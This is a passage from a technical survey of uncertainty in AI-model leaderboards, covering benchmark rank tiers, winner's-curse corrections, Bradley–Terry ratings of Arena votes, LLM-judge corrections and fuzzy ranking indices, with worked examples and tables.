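RULER then groups the entries into tiers. It cuts 10% of each entry's redraws from each end of its rank distribution, leaving a range of ranks that covers at least 80% of the distribution. Starting from the top, it adds entries to a tier as long as all their ranges share at least one rank. On SWE-bench Verified, the ranges of the first 13 entries all include rank 6, so these entries form the top tier. Two entries whose ranges don't overlap can't be in the same tier, as they could under a rule that only required neighbouring ranges to overlap.

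The size of the top tier depends heavily on how much of each distribution the ranges retain:

| Share of redraws retained | Entries in the top tier | Tiers in total |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 | 15 |
| 90% | 15 | 13 |
| 95% | 24 | 11 |
| 99% | 29 | 8 |

Every row uses the same redraws. With 95% intervals, nearly twice as many entries would be tied for the lead as the published 13. The percentages are shares of redraws and do not guarantee how often the ranges contain the true ranks.

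The top tier also depends on what counts as one observation. When Xu and colleagues let all the tasks from a code repository rise or fall together, the correction for first place rose only from 1.12 to 1.16 points, but the top tier shrank from 13 entries to four. The tier may have shrunk partly because the clustered version used noise at the scale of the full benchmark, which is smaller than the noise of a 268-task redraw. Xu and colleagues treat the result as a stress test because there are only 12 repositories.

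### Results on 14 benchmarks

The full study covers 14 benchmarks from five families: SWE-bench and its variants, Tau2-Bench (simulated customer service), LiveBench (tasks in areas such as coding and language), and AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench, which both use AI judges to mark open-ended answers.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Correction (points) | Entries in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
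| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 0.9 | 13 |
| SWE-bench Bash-only | 500 | 41 | 76.8% | 1.1 | 6 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 510 | 12 | 36.5% | 0.6 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 1.5 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 395 | 14 | 44.3% | 0.9 | 4 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 3.1 | 5 |
| Tau2 Retail | 114 | 7 | 84.2% | 2.2 | 5 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 0.2 | 1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.8% | 0.5 | 3 |
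| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 0.1 | 2 |
| LiveBench, pooled | 318 | 81 | 77.6% | 0.1 | 1 |
| LiveBench Coding | 128 | 81 | 86.7% | 1.1 | 2 |
| LiveBench Language | 140 | 81 | 69.8% | 1.9 | 4 |
| LiveBench Instruction Following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 3.9 | 19 |

The corrections to the first-place scores range from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceed one point on seven benchmarks. The two benchmarks with 50 tasks have the largest corrections. Several entries share the top tier on 12 of the 14 benchmarks.

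A small correction doesn't always mean the winner is clear. WildBench's correction is only 0.09 points, yet two models share its top tier because the gaps between scores and the noise are both small. On the pooled LiveBench tasks, by contrast, the leader came first in 99% of redraws.

These estimates account only for luck in the selection of tasks. They treat the recorded answers and the judges' marks as fixed, so the scores still include luck from running each model only once. They also cannot show whether a developer chose an entry from several hidden variants, or whether a model saw the tasks in training.

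### Tests of the correction

Nobody knows the true scores on a real benchmark, so Xu and colleagues tested the correction by splitting each benchmark's tasks in half at random. They ranked the models on one half and then scored the same models on the other, so that the luck that affected the ranking would not affect the second set of scores. Across the 14 benchmarks, with 200 splits of each, the winner's score on the first half was off by an average of 2.38 points. The correction reduced this error to 0.73 points, and it removed about half of the error at ranks two to five. Halving a benchmark raises the inflation by a factor of about √2, so the errors before correction are larger than they would be on the full set of tasks.

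The correction worked less well on some benchmarks than on average. On SWE-bench Verified, the error in the winning score fell from 1.96 points to 0.18, but on LiveBench Instruction Following it fell only from 7.8 to 3.2. On Tau2 Airline, the correction turned an overstatement of 4.4 points into an understatement of 1.6.

A second test used 100 simulated benchmarks with known true scores, modelled on SWE-bench Verified. Xu and colleagues compared several corrections to the winner's score:

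| Correction | Average overstatement left (points) | Typical error (root mean square, points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| m-out-of-N bootstrap | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| Sample splitting | 0.06 | 1.64 |
| Shrinkage | 1.10 | 1.75 |

The ordinary bootstrap removed about 68% of the inflation and the m-out-of-N version about 85%, close to the 71% and 81% that the two-model formula predicts. Sample splitting, which estimates the inflation from repeated half-splits, removed almost all of it, but its corrections varied more. Even a good correction leaves a typical error of about 1.5 points (last column), because it removes the average overstatement across many winners, and any particular winner may have been more or less lucky than average.

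### How many tasks would halve the inflation

Suppose that several models are tied for the lead and clearly ahead of the rest. On N tasks, each one's score equals the common true score plus noise of the form Z/√N, where the spread of Z doesn't depend on N. The winner is the tied model with the largest Z, so the expected inflation is

inflation = δ/√N, where δ is the expected value of the largest Z

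The expected inflation is proportional to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the first-place correction of 1.12 points on 500 tasks gives a δ of about 25. Reducing the expected inflation to half a point would take about 2,500 tasks, and reducing it to a tenth of a point about 63,000.

These numbers are for a fixed set of entries whose leaders are exactly tied. If the leaders really differ, a larger benchmark eventually separates them, and the inflation then falls faster than the formula predicts. Adding entries of similar quality would increase the inflation again.

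### Choosing a ranking for a decision

Rank distributions describe the uncertainty in an order, but a user still needs a way to decide what to do about it. *Invidious Comparisons* (Gu and Koenker, 2020) treats ranking as a decision with a stated loss, which is a rule for how bad each kind of mistake is. It recounts a 1950 result by Bahadur for a user who wants a model as close as possible to the best. If the scores are equally precise, the user should take the top scorer. Dividing the choice among several models because a test found no significant difference does worse on average. A buyer choosing between A, B and C should therefore pick A, even though tests find no significant difference among the three.

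Other decisions need an estimate of each model's true score. Shrinkage provides one by pulling every score towards the average of all the models, and it pulls hardest on the least precise scores. If the true scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ², and a model's measured score y has standard error σ, the best estimate of its true score is

μ + ρ(y − μ), where ρ = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

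This estimate, the posterior mean, minimises expected squared error. A user who wants to shortlist the true top 5% of models cares instead about the number of wrong and missed picks. Gu and Koenker show that the best ranking for this user orders models by the posterior probability that their true score is in the top 5%.

If all the scores are equally precise, both rules give the same order as the raw scores. On a benchmark where every model answers the same questions, shrinkage therefore changes the scores much more than the ranks. The orders can differ when precision varies, as it does on leaderboards where some models have far fewer votes. In an invented example, true scores average 60 with a standard deviation of 10, so the top 5% starts at about 76.4:

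| Model | Measured score | Standard error | Posterior mean | Probability of being in the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 74 | 2 | 73.5 | 6% |
| Q | 76 | 6 | 71.8 | 18% |

P is the better choice for someone who will use one model and wants the highest expected performance. Further testing is more worthwhile for Q, because its score is uncertain enough that it has a real chance of being exceptional.

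Ranking candidates by the wrong criterion can miss many of the best ones. In one of Gu and Koenker's examples, 5% of candidates are far better than the rest. Ranking candidates by the probability that they are better than zero, a conventional hypothesis test, found 39% of this group. Ranking them by the probability that they belong to the top 5% found 69%. Both rules allowed at most 10% of their picks to be wrong.

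All these calculations depend on the assumed distribution of true scores. The shrinkage method that did poorly in the simulation by Xu and colleagues assumed that true scores followed a beta distribution and ignored the correlation between models. It lowered the winner's score by only 0.32 points on average. Gu and Koenker prefer to estimate the distribution from the data without assuming its shape, which the simulation did not test.

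Even an ideal rule picks some wrong candidates when scores are noisy. Gu and Koenker considered a user who knows the exact distribution of true scores and tries to pick the top tenth of candidates. When the noise was as large as the real differences, 53% of the picks did not belong in the top tenth. When the variance of the true scores was five times that of the noise, 30% were still wrong, although half of those were within a quarter of a standard deviation of the threshold. To make fewer mistakes, the user can limit the expected share of wrong picks and accept a shorter list. In one example with a 20% limit, the rule selected far fewer than the 5% of candidates it was allowed to choose.

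## Bradley–Terry ratings and their uncertainty

Arena collects votes between pairs of models rather than scoring each model separately, as a benchmark does, and most voters see only a few of the models. The Bradley–Terry model turns these votes into one rating per model. Standard formulas estimate the uncertainty in these ratings, but they cover only chance variation in the votes and rest on assumptions that real voters can violate.

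### From win probabilities to ratings

Suppose that model i has a positive strength πᵢ and beats model j with probability πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). The odds of a win are then the ratio of the two strengths. If sᵢ is the natural logarithm of πᵢ, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by πᵢ gives

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that A beats B is the logistic function of the difference in their strengths, so odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1 in each case. The model then predicts that A beats C with odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time, though real voters may not follow this pattern.

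Leaderboards usually show strengths on the scale of chess ratings, where a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400))

One unit of s equals 400/ln 10, or 173.7 points. A 10-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 51.4%, a 100-point lead to 64%, and a 400-point lead to 91%.

A post by Arena describes a different conversion from the chess scale. It multiplies natural-log strengths by 400 and adds 1,000, so a 400-point lead would mean only a 73% chance of winning. The published ratings fit the chess scale better. LMArena published variances for the top ten models in a dataset of about 140,000 votes. Each vote compares two models, so all the models in the dataset make about 280,000 appearances in total. On the post's scale, variances that small would require about 410,000 appearances by the top ten alone, which is more than the dataset contains, while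 the chess scale requires about 78,000.

### Fitting the strengths

Maximum likelihood picks the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. If wᵢⱼ is the number of times i beat j, the quantity to maximise is

log-likelihood = Σ wᵢⱼ ln P(i beats j)

The slope of this sum with respect to sᵢ is the number of votes model i won minus the number the formula predicts. At the maximum every slope is zero, so each model's predicted wins equal its actual wins. A model that wins 60% of its votes against strong opponents therefore gets a higher rating than one that wins 60% against weak ones.

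Models can be rated on one scale only if votes connect them all, directly or through other models. A model that has won every vote has no finite estimate, because raising its strength always improves the fit. Adding a penalty for large strengths makes the estimate finite but pulls the estimates towards zero.

### How many votes a gap needs

Suppose one model beats another in 540 of 1,000 votes. The fitted win rate is 54%, and the rating gap is 400 × log₁₀(540/460), or 27.9 points.

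The standard error comes from the curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak. If the peak is sharp, even a small change in the gap fits the votes noticeably worse. For two models the curvature is n·p(1 − p), here 1,000 × 0.54 × 0.46, or 248.4. The standard error is one over the square root of the curvature, which is 0.0634, or 11.0 points. The 95% interval extends 21.6 points either side of the estimate, from roughly 6 to 50 points, which corresponds to win rates from 50.9% to 57.1%.

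For evenly matched models the standard error is 347.4/√n points, so a 95% interval of ±h points needs

n = (1.96 × 347.4 / h)²

Estimating the rating gap between two models with an interval of ±10 points takes about 4,600 direct votes, and ±5 points takes about 18,500. An evaluator needs about 9,500 votes, roughly twice as many as for the ±10-point interval, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point lead at the 5% significance level.

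Indirect votes are less informative. If two models never meet but both face a third of equal strength, the variances of the two estimated rating differences add up, so an interval of ±10 points takes about 9,300 votes for each pairing, four times as many in total as direct votes would take. Votes between mismatched models are also less informative. When one model's win probability p is 0.9, p(1 − p) is 0.09 instead of the 0.25 for an even match, so the same precision on the rating scale takes 2.8 times as many votes. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena*, the paper that introduced the platform, that Arena concentrated votes on pairs of similar models because their order was the most uncertain.

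By January 2024, Arena averaged about 8,000 votes per model. A model with that many votes against evenly matched opponents of known strength has a standard error of 3.9 points. The ratings of two such models must be about 11 points apart to differ significantly, even without a correction for multiple comparisons.

### Ties

The basic model has no outcome for ties, but voters often choose them. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) reports that 20.4% of 1.37 million Arena comparisons up to September 2024 were ties. Chiang and colleagues treated each tie as half a win for each model.

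The treatment of ties affects the size of the gaps. Suppose the 1,000 votes in the example were 440 wins, 360 losses and 200 ties. Counting ties as half wins gives the same 54% and the same gap of 28 points. Dropping the ties leaves a 440–360 result and a gap of 35 points. With several models, the two rules can also produce different rankings, because some pairs tie more often than others.

Other statistical models give ties their own probability. In the Rao–Kupper model, a voter declares a tie when the perceived difference falls below a threshold. In the Davidson model, the chance of a tie is proportional to the square root of the product of the two strengths. Both make ties most likely between AI models of equal strength, and both use a single tie parameter for every pair. Ameli and colleagues found a single parameter too rigid for Arena's data, with errors above 10% on ties. Letting it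 vary by pair reduced the errors by two orders of magnitude. The top AI models' ranks were stable across all the versions they compared, so modeling ties better does not necessarily change the ranking.

### Curvature, sandwich and bootstrap errors

The curvature formula assumes that votes vary exactly as the fitted probabilities imply. Counting ties as half wins breaks this assumption, because a result of one half is always close to a prediction near one half. The sandwich formula replaces the assumed variation with the variation in the data:

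variance = H⁻¹ G H⁻¹

Here H is the curvature, and G sums the squared differences between each result and its prediction in a matrix indexed by model. If the fitted probabilities are correct and there are no ties, G is close to H, so the sandwich formula gives roughly H⁻¹. In the example with 200 ties, the standard error is 9.9 points from the sandwich formula and 11.0 from the curvature formula, so the curvature formula gives an interval about 12% too wide.

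The sandwich formula also works when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, as Chiang and colleagues emphasise. In that case the interval is for the strengths that would best fit an unlimited number of votes. It measures how precisely the data determine those strengths, but not how well the strengths describe voters' preferences.

The bootstrap resamples the votes with replacement many times, refits all the ratings each time and measures how much they vary. It needs no formula for the variance but requires hundreds of fits. Chiang and colleagues compared one version of it with the sandwich formula in simulations and chose the sandwich formula because its intervals were smaller in large samples. The older public code for the leaderboard used the bootstrap. Its replacement, Arena-Rank, calculates the intervals from a closed-form formula, which LMArena does not name in its announcement. LMArena reports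 that this change and others made the code more than 30 times faster.

### Uneven pairings

Arena does not show every pair of models equally often, so Chiang and colleagues divided each vote's contribution to the log-likelihood by the probability of showing that pair. This makes every pair count equally in the fit. Arena-Rank also has a reweighting feature, which LMArena added to treat models with fewer votes fairly.

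If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, the weights would add noise, because a few votes on rare pairs would count heavily, but they would not change what the ratings estimate. If the model is wrong, the weights can determine the order. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. With equal weights, all three get the same rating. If A and B meet ten times as often as the other pairs and the votes are not reweighted, A comes out 60 points above B, with C halfway between. More votes in the same proportions would narrow the intervals around these ratings but would not change the ratings themselves.

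### Elo updates

The Elo system, which chess federations use, applies the same win probabilities but updates the ratings after every game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − predicted result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of each update. Each update moves the rating to fit the latest vote better. Elo gives recent votes more weight than old ones, and its ratings depend on the order of the votes, whereas a Bradley–Terry fit uses all the votes at once, so their order doesn't matter.

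Elo ratings never settle because the update steps don't shrink as votes accumulate. With a K of 4, the rating gap between two evenly matched models keeps fluctuating around its true value with a standard deviation of about 26 points. A Bradley–Terry fit reaches that precision after about 170 votes. However, Elo can follow a model whose strength changes, for instance after an unannounced update, while a single Bradley–Terry fit averages over the old and new versions. Arena used Elo at first, then switched to Bradley–Terry because its ratings are better for statistical estimation.

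### The choice of reference

Adding 50 points to every rating changes no win probability, so votes provide information only about the differences between ratings. To assign individual ratings, a leaderboard's operators have to fix the scale, for example by setting one model's rating or the average rating to a chosen value. Ameli and colleagues prove that the likelihood's curvature matrix has no inverse without this choice, because shifting all the ratings together doesn't change the likelihood. They conclude that finding the uncertainty of a single rating is an ill-posed problem.

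Once the scale is fixed, each interval has a clear meaning, but it is an interval for the difference between a model and the reference. A different reference gives different intervals. In an invented example, models X, Y and Z have ratings of 1012, 1001 and 987, and each pair has 1,000 votes:

| Fixed quantity | X | Y | Z | Do X and Z overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all three | 1002–1022 | 991–1011 | 977–997 | No |
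| Y's rating | 994–1030 | 1001 exactly | 969–1005 | Yes |
| Z's rating | 994–1030 | 983–1019 | 987 exactly | No |

Every row uses the same votes. Under Arena's overlap rule, X could rank third if Y is the reference, but no lower than second otherwise. The 95% interval for the gap between X and Z is 7 to 43 points whichever model is the reference, so rank intervals should be computed from the intervals for these gaps.

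The problem is worst when the reference is a model with few votes, because its uncertainty widens every other interval. It is mild when a leaderboard with many well-connected models fixes the average. If 100 models all meet equally often, the errors of two centred ratings have a correlation of only about −0.01, so adding their variances gives almost the right error for the gap. Two models that mostly face each other, or share a few unusual opponents, can have much more strongly correlated errors. Arena-Rank's sample output gives one variance per model and no covariances, so a reader cannot calculate the exact error of a gap from it.

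### From strengths to ranks

*Uncertainty quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model* (2021), by Gao, Shen and Zhang, gives a theory for large tables. When there are many models and enough votes, the maximum-likelihood estimate of a centred strength is approximately normal, with variance

Var(sᵢ) ≈ 1 / Σⱼ nᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ(1 − pᵢⱼ)

where nᵢⱼ is the number of votes between i and j, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that i wins. The errors of any few models are nearly independent, so the variance of a gap is roughly the sum of two such terms. Earlier work had fixed one model's strength at zero, which puts that model's error into every other estimate. The spectral estimator, a faster method that reads the strengths off a random walk between the models, also has a normal limit but a larger variance.

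Gao, Shen and Zhang use these limits to build confidence intervals for the individual strengths, and from those they derive an interval for the rank of a chosen competitor. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) argue in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* for starting from the gaps between strengths, because rank intervals derived from separate strength intervals can be needlessly wide. Their procedure is close to the one in csranks, but it uses Bradley–Terry gaps instead of score differences and estimates the covariances of the strengths with a bootstrap. The order of two models counts as settled if the interval for their gap excludes zero. The results are the same whichever model serves as the reference.

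### Voters and style

All these formulas treat votes as independent. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that Arena's public data do not identify voters, so one person may have cast many of the votes. The design effect for clustered questions also applies to votes clustered by person. If the 1,000 votes in the two-model example came from 50 people with 20 votes each, and each person's votes had a correlation of 0.1, the variance would be 2.9 times as large. The interval for the 28-point gap would then run from −9 to 65, and the lead would no longer be significant. A bootstrap that redraws whole voters would account for this correlation, but it requires data on who cast each vote. Chiang and colleagues developed a test for IP addresses with unusual voting patterns, which can catch manipulation but does not correct for the correlation between an ordinary person's votes.

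Voters may also prefer an answer for its style. Arena-Rank includes a version of the model with contextual features, which LMArena uses for its style-controlled leaderboards. Features such as an answer's length or formatting enter the log-odds next to the strengths:

log-odds that i beats j = sᵢ − sⱼ + β(fᵢ − fⱼ)

Here f is the style feature of each answer, and the fit estimates β, the feature's effect on votes. If β is 0.2 per standard deviation of length, a model whose answers are one standard deviation longer than its opponents' would gain about 35 points from length. The adjusted rating excludes those points.

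The adjusted rating estimates which model would win if both answers had the same style. This is useful to someone who thinks voters are too impressed by long answers, but it can penalise a model whose answers are long because they are more complete. The intervals don't reflect this ambiguity because they treat the list of style features as fixed. They also don't account for developers publishing only the best of several private variants.

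Arena's extended model allows each side of a comparison to have several parts, and adds their strengths together. Arena used it in Agent Arena to rank models, tools and frameworks together, and in RedTeam Arena to rank models, players and the phrases that players tried to make the models produce. If a framework appears with only one model, a new form of the reference problem arises, because the votes are enough to estimate their combined strength but not how much each contributes. Adding a penalty produces a unique answer, but the penalty rather than the data determines how that strength is divided between them.

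### Ratings that depend on the prompt

A single rating averages over everything voters ask. Avelar Menendez and colleagues let each model's strength depend on the prompt:

sᵢ(x) = aᵢ + bᵢ·x

The vector x describes the prompt, aᵢ is the model's strength when x is zero, and bᵢ contains the effect of each feature on that strength. They fitted this to ten models in Arena's 140,000-vote dataset, leaving out ties and using ten category tags as features. The table shows estimated ranks for prompts with a single tag, with 95% marginal intervals in parentheses:

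| Model | Code | Creativity | Specificity | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 2 (1–4) | 3 (2–7) | 3 (2–9) | 3 (1–7) |
| Grok-4 | 5 (3–8) | 1 (1–2) | 1 (1) | 2 (1–7) |
| Qwen-Max | 1 (1–4) | 4 (2–9) | 10 (6–10) | 1 (1–7) |
| Amazon Nova | 10 (9–10) | 10 (10) | 8 (2–10) | 9 (7–10) |

Several models swap places between columns, but most of the intervals are wide enough that the swaps could be due to chance. The clearest contrast is between combinations of tags. Qwen-Max ranked second on complex coding prompts (interval 1–3) but ninth on creative prompts (4–10). Grok-4 ranked last on complex coding prompts (10–10) and first on creative prompts (1–1).

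These intervals are valid for one model and one kind of prompt chosen in advance, so they give no guarantee for an entry picked from a large table because it is the most striking. The formula also assumes that the effects of a prompt's tags can be added together. Real prompts often have several tags, so an estimate for a prompt with just one depends heavily on that assumption.

A second analysis used prompt length as the only feature, with five older models and about 55,000 votes. For prompts under 240 tokens (short pieces of text), GPT-4-1106 was the only model that could rank first, except at a few lengths near the boundaries of the reported ranges. From 1,127 tokens upwards, every model's rank interval was 1–5. The intervals widen as the formula extrapolates to longer prompts, because a small error in the estimated effect of each token is multiplied by the prompt's length. The wide intervals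 therefore don't show that the models were equally good on long prompts.

### Sharing votes between tasks

Fitting a separate Bradley–Terry model to each task avoids assumptions about how tasks are related, but leaves few votes for each task. *Low Rank for Rank* (Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun, 2026) instead arranges the strengths in a table with a row for each task and a column for each model, and assumes that every row is a mixture of a few shared profiles. Votes on one task therefore also help to estimate strengths on the others. With ten tasks, 30 models and three profiles, this assumption reduces the free values from 290 to 108.

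The method first fits the whole table with a penalty that favours few profiles, then refines the estimates for each model and task. A further correction removes most of the bias in each gap and gives its standard error. A bootstrap then finds a critical value for all the gaps of interest at once, which determines the gaps where one model is clearly better. Counting the models clearly better or worse than a given model gives its rank interval. At the stated confidence, a model is in the top ten if its worst possible rank is 10 or better, and outside it if its best possible rank is 11 or worse. If the interval includes both 10 and 11, the data don't settle whether the model is in the top ten.

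Li and colleagues tested this on 81,150 Arena votes. For one model, gemini-2.5-pro, they measured how often each method settled whether it was in the top ten on a task, with simultaneous intervals across all ten tasks:

| Share of votes used | Settled, shared profiles | Settled, separate fits | Average interval width, shared | Average interval width, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 4% | 17.4 | 23.2 |
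| 30% | 43% | 12% | 12.7 | 19.6 |
| 50% | 74% | 27% | 7.9 | 15.1 |
| 100% | 87% | 61% | 6.7 | 9.1 |

Sharing helps most when votes are scarce and can make results worse when there are many. With half of the votes, separate fits identified the top five models slightly more accurately than sharing did. With all the votes, they also gave narrower intervals for gemini-2.5-pro's rank on mathematics alone.

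Li and colleagues had no independent measure of the models' true strengths, so they used the separate fits to all the votes as the truth. This favours separate fits as the sample grows. They also chose three profiles by examining those fits, which favours the shared method. In simulations with 50 tasks, 50 models and known strengths, the shared method's intervals for single tasks always contained the true rank. However, with 16,000 votes the intervals were still 37 places wide on average, compared with 45 for separate fits.

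### Adding votes from model judges

Another response to scarce votes is to ask a language model to judge the answers. Its votes are cheap, but its preferences may differ from people's, and collecting more of them does not remove that bias. Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, combined a large set of judge votes with a small set of comparisons that both the judge and people had voted on. They estimated each model's win rate against a random opponent, which requires no Bradley–Terry assumption:

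estimate = λ × judge's rate on the large set − (λ × judge's rate on the small set − people's rate on the small set)

The weight λ controls how much the estimate relies on the judge, and at zero the estimate uses only the human votes. Suppose that λ is 1 and that the judge picks a model in 60% of comparisons in the large set. In the small set, the judge picks it in 58% of comparisons and people pick it in 52%. The judge's rate appears to be 6 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 54%.

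The gain depends on how well the judge predicts individual votes. With unlimited judge votes and the best λ, the variance falls to 1 − r² times its value without the judge, where r is the correlation between the judge's votes and people's. For evenly matched models without ties, a judge that agrees with people 80% of the time has an r of 0.6. Each human vote then adds as much precision as about 1.6 human votes would without the judge, so even a good judge cannot replace a large human sample.

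Chatzi and colleagues rank models by building a joint confidence region for all the win rates. They count two models as different if the region contains no point where their win rates are equal. With a large enough sample, all the rank intervals are correct at once with roughly the stated probability. The test is strict because the region is an ellipsoid. With 12 models and 95% confidence, the gap between two models' win rates must exceed 4.6 standard errors, compared with about 3.3 for a method that controls only the largest gap.

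The test of the method covered 12 models and was repeated 1,000 times. Each repetition used 6,336 comparisons, 990 of which had human votes. With GPT-4's votes alone, seven of the 12 models, including the top two, had a different most likely rank from the one based on all the human votes. Adding the human correction reduced this to three. Using GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus as the judge improved on the 990 human votes alone, but using GPT-3.5 did not. The guarantee assumes truthful, independent votes from a fixed population, and the method needs votes on every pair of models.

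Later work relaxes some of these conditions. Platforms such as Arena choose pairs based on earlier votes, and *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) accounts for this by weighting each human vote by the inverse of the probability of showing that pair. It also sets the judge's weight separately for each pair, so that unhelpful predictions have little influence. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) addresses models new to a leaderboard.

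*Who can we trust?* (2026) combines votes from several model judges in a Bradley–Terry fit that gives each judge a reliability parameter, so judges that are worse at telling answers apart count for less. The fit can estimate these parameters from the judges' own votes. If all the judges share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, they will agree and appear reliable, and only human votes can reveal the error.

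## Fuzzy ranking indices

Fuzzy ranking indices order fuzzy numbers, which describe an uncertain quantity by giving each possible value a degree of membership from 0 to 1. Unlike rank intervals, bootstraps and Bradley–Terry fits, they don't need a sampling model, which describes how the results could have differed with other questions or votes. Lotfi Zadeh introduced fuzzy sets in 1965, and decision analysts use fuzzy numbers to choose between options, such as suppliers, whose qualities people can only estimate. An evaluator could apply these indices to a leaderboard by turning each model's score and interval into a fuzzy number.

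### Triangular fuzzy numbers

The simplest fuzzy number is a triangle (a, b, c), where a is the lowest possible value, b the most plausible and c the highest. Membership rises in a straight line from 0 at a to 1 at b, then falls back to 0 at c:

μ(x) = (x − a)/(b − a) for x between a and b

μ(x) = (c − x)/(c − b) for x between b and c

Membership is zero outside the range from a to c. The level cut at α contains every value with a membership of at least α, so it runs from a + α(b − a) to c − α(c − b). As α goes from 0 to 1, the cut shrinks from the full range to the single value b.

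A pair of triangles from dos Santos Filho (2025), in *Regular Orders for Triangular Fuzzy Numbers and the Weak Law of Trichotomy*, shows how much the choice of index can matter:

P = (0.35, 0.50, 1.00)

Q = (0.15, 0.65, 0.80)

Subtracting every value of Q from 1.15 gives P, so the two are mirror images. They have the same width, but the long side is the upper one in P and the lower one in Q.

The Klir–Yuan order ranks one triangle at least as high as another if each of its three values is at least as high as the corresponding value of the other. This order is only partial. It cannot rank P against Q, because P has the higher lowest and highest values but Q has the higher most plausible value. *Admissible orders on fuzzy numbers* (Zumelzu and colleagues, 2020) studies total orders that keep all the Klir–Yuan comparisons and add a rule for the remaining pairs.

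Wang and Kerre's *Reasonable properties for the ordering of fuzzy quantities. I* (2001) counted more than 35 attempts to order fuzzy quantities. Some reduce each quantity to a single value, some compare it with a reference, and others compare the quantities in pairs.

### Reducing each number to one value

The centroid is the balance point of the triangle. Wang and Deng (2018), in *OWA aggregation of multi-criteria with mixed uncertain fuzzy satisfactions*, give its formula as

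centroid = (a + b + c)/3

The centroid of P is 0.617 and that of Q is 0.533, so P ranks first.

Yager, whose *A procedure for ordering fuzzy subsets of the unit interval* appeared in 1981, proposed averaging the midpoints of all the level cuts. The midpoint of the cut at α is (1 − α)(a + c)/2 + αb. Averaging over α from 0 to 1 gives

Yager's average = (a + 2b + c)/4

This is 0.588 for P and 0.563 for Q, so P is again first, but by less.

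The two formulas differ only in the weight they give to b, the most plausible value. Q's most plausible value is 0.15 higher than P's, while the sum of P's lowest and highest values is 0.40 higher than Q's. The centroid ranks P first if the difference in sums is larger than the difference in b, and Yager's average ranks P first if it is more than twice as large. Both indices therefore rank P first. If P's highest value were 0.85 instead of 1.00, the difference in sums would be 0.25, and the centroid would still rank P first but Yager's average would rank Q first.

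### Comparing with a maximizing and a minimizing set

Chen's *Ranking fuzzy numbers with maximizing set and minimizing set* (1985) uses references built from the options themselves. Let m be the lowest value that any of the fuzzy numbers can take and M the highest. In the linear version, membership in the maximizing set rises from 0 at m to 1 at M, and membership in the minimizing set falls from 1 to 0 over the same range. The index depends on the heights at which these lines cross the two sides of a triangle:

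upper crossing U = (c − m)/((M − m) + (c − b))

lower crossing L = (M − a)/((M − m) + (b − a))

index = (U + 1 − L)/2

For P and Q, m is 0.15 and M is 1.00. P has an upper crossing of 0.630 and a lower crossing of 0.650, so its index is 0.490. Q has an upper crossing of 0.650 and a lower crossing of 0.630, so its index is 0.510 and it ranks first.

Each option's index depends on m and M, which come from the whole list, so adding another option can change the order of the first two. Suppose the scale has no upper limit and someone adds a much better option, (2.0, 2.2, 2.4). P's index becomes 0.2275 and Q's becomes 0.2263, so P now ranks above Q although neither option's values have changed. For this pair, the order reverses whenever the range from m to M exceeds 1.95, so it can't reverse if all values lie between 0 and 1.

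### Degrees of possibility and necessity

In 1983, Dubois and Prade proposed comparing fuzzy numbers in pairs. They showed in *Ranking fuzzy numbers in the setting of possibility theory* that four indices are generally enough to describe the relative position of two numbers. The best known is the possibility that X is at least Y:

Poss(X ≥ Y) = the largest value of min(μX(x), μY(y)) over all x ≥ y

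The possibility that Q is at least P is 1, because Q's most plausible value is higher than P's. The possibility that P is at least Q is the height at which P's upper side crosses Q's lower side, which is (1.00 − 0.15)/(0.50 + 0.50), or 0.85. These aren't probabilities, so they don't have to add up to 1. When both are close to 1, either order is plausible.

The strict necessity that X exceeds Y is 1 − Poss(Y ≥ X). It is 0.15 for Q over P and 0 for P over Q. The other two indices compare matching sides of the triangles. For X = (a, b, c) and Y = (a′, b′, c′), and with results limited to between 0 and 1, they are

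strict possibility = (c − b′)/((c − b) + (c′ − b′))

necessity = (b − a′)/((b − a) + (b′ − a′))

Both indices are 0.54 for P over Q and 0.46 for Q over P. Except at the limits, strict possibility ranks two triangles by b + c, so it favors a high best case, while necessity ranks them by a + b, so it favors a high worst case.

| Index | P | Q | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most plausible value | 0.50 | 0.65 | Q |
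| Centroid | 0.617 | 0.533 | P |
| Yager's average | 0.588 | 0.563 | P |
| Chen's index | 0.490 | 0.510 | Q |
| Possibility of being at least the other | 0.85 | 1 | Q |
| Strict possibility | 0.54 | 0.46 | P |
| Necessity | 0.54 | 0.46 | P |
| Strict necessity | 0 | 0.15 | Q |

### How often the indices disagree

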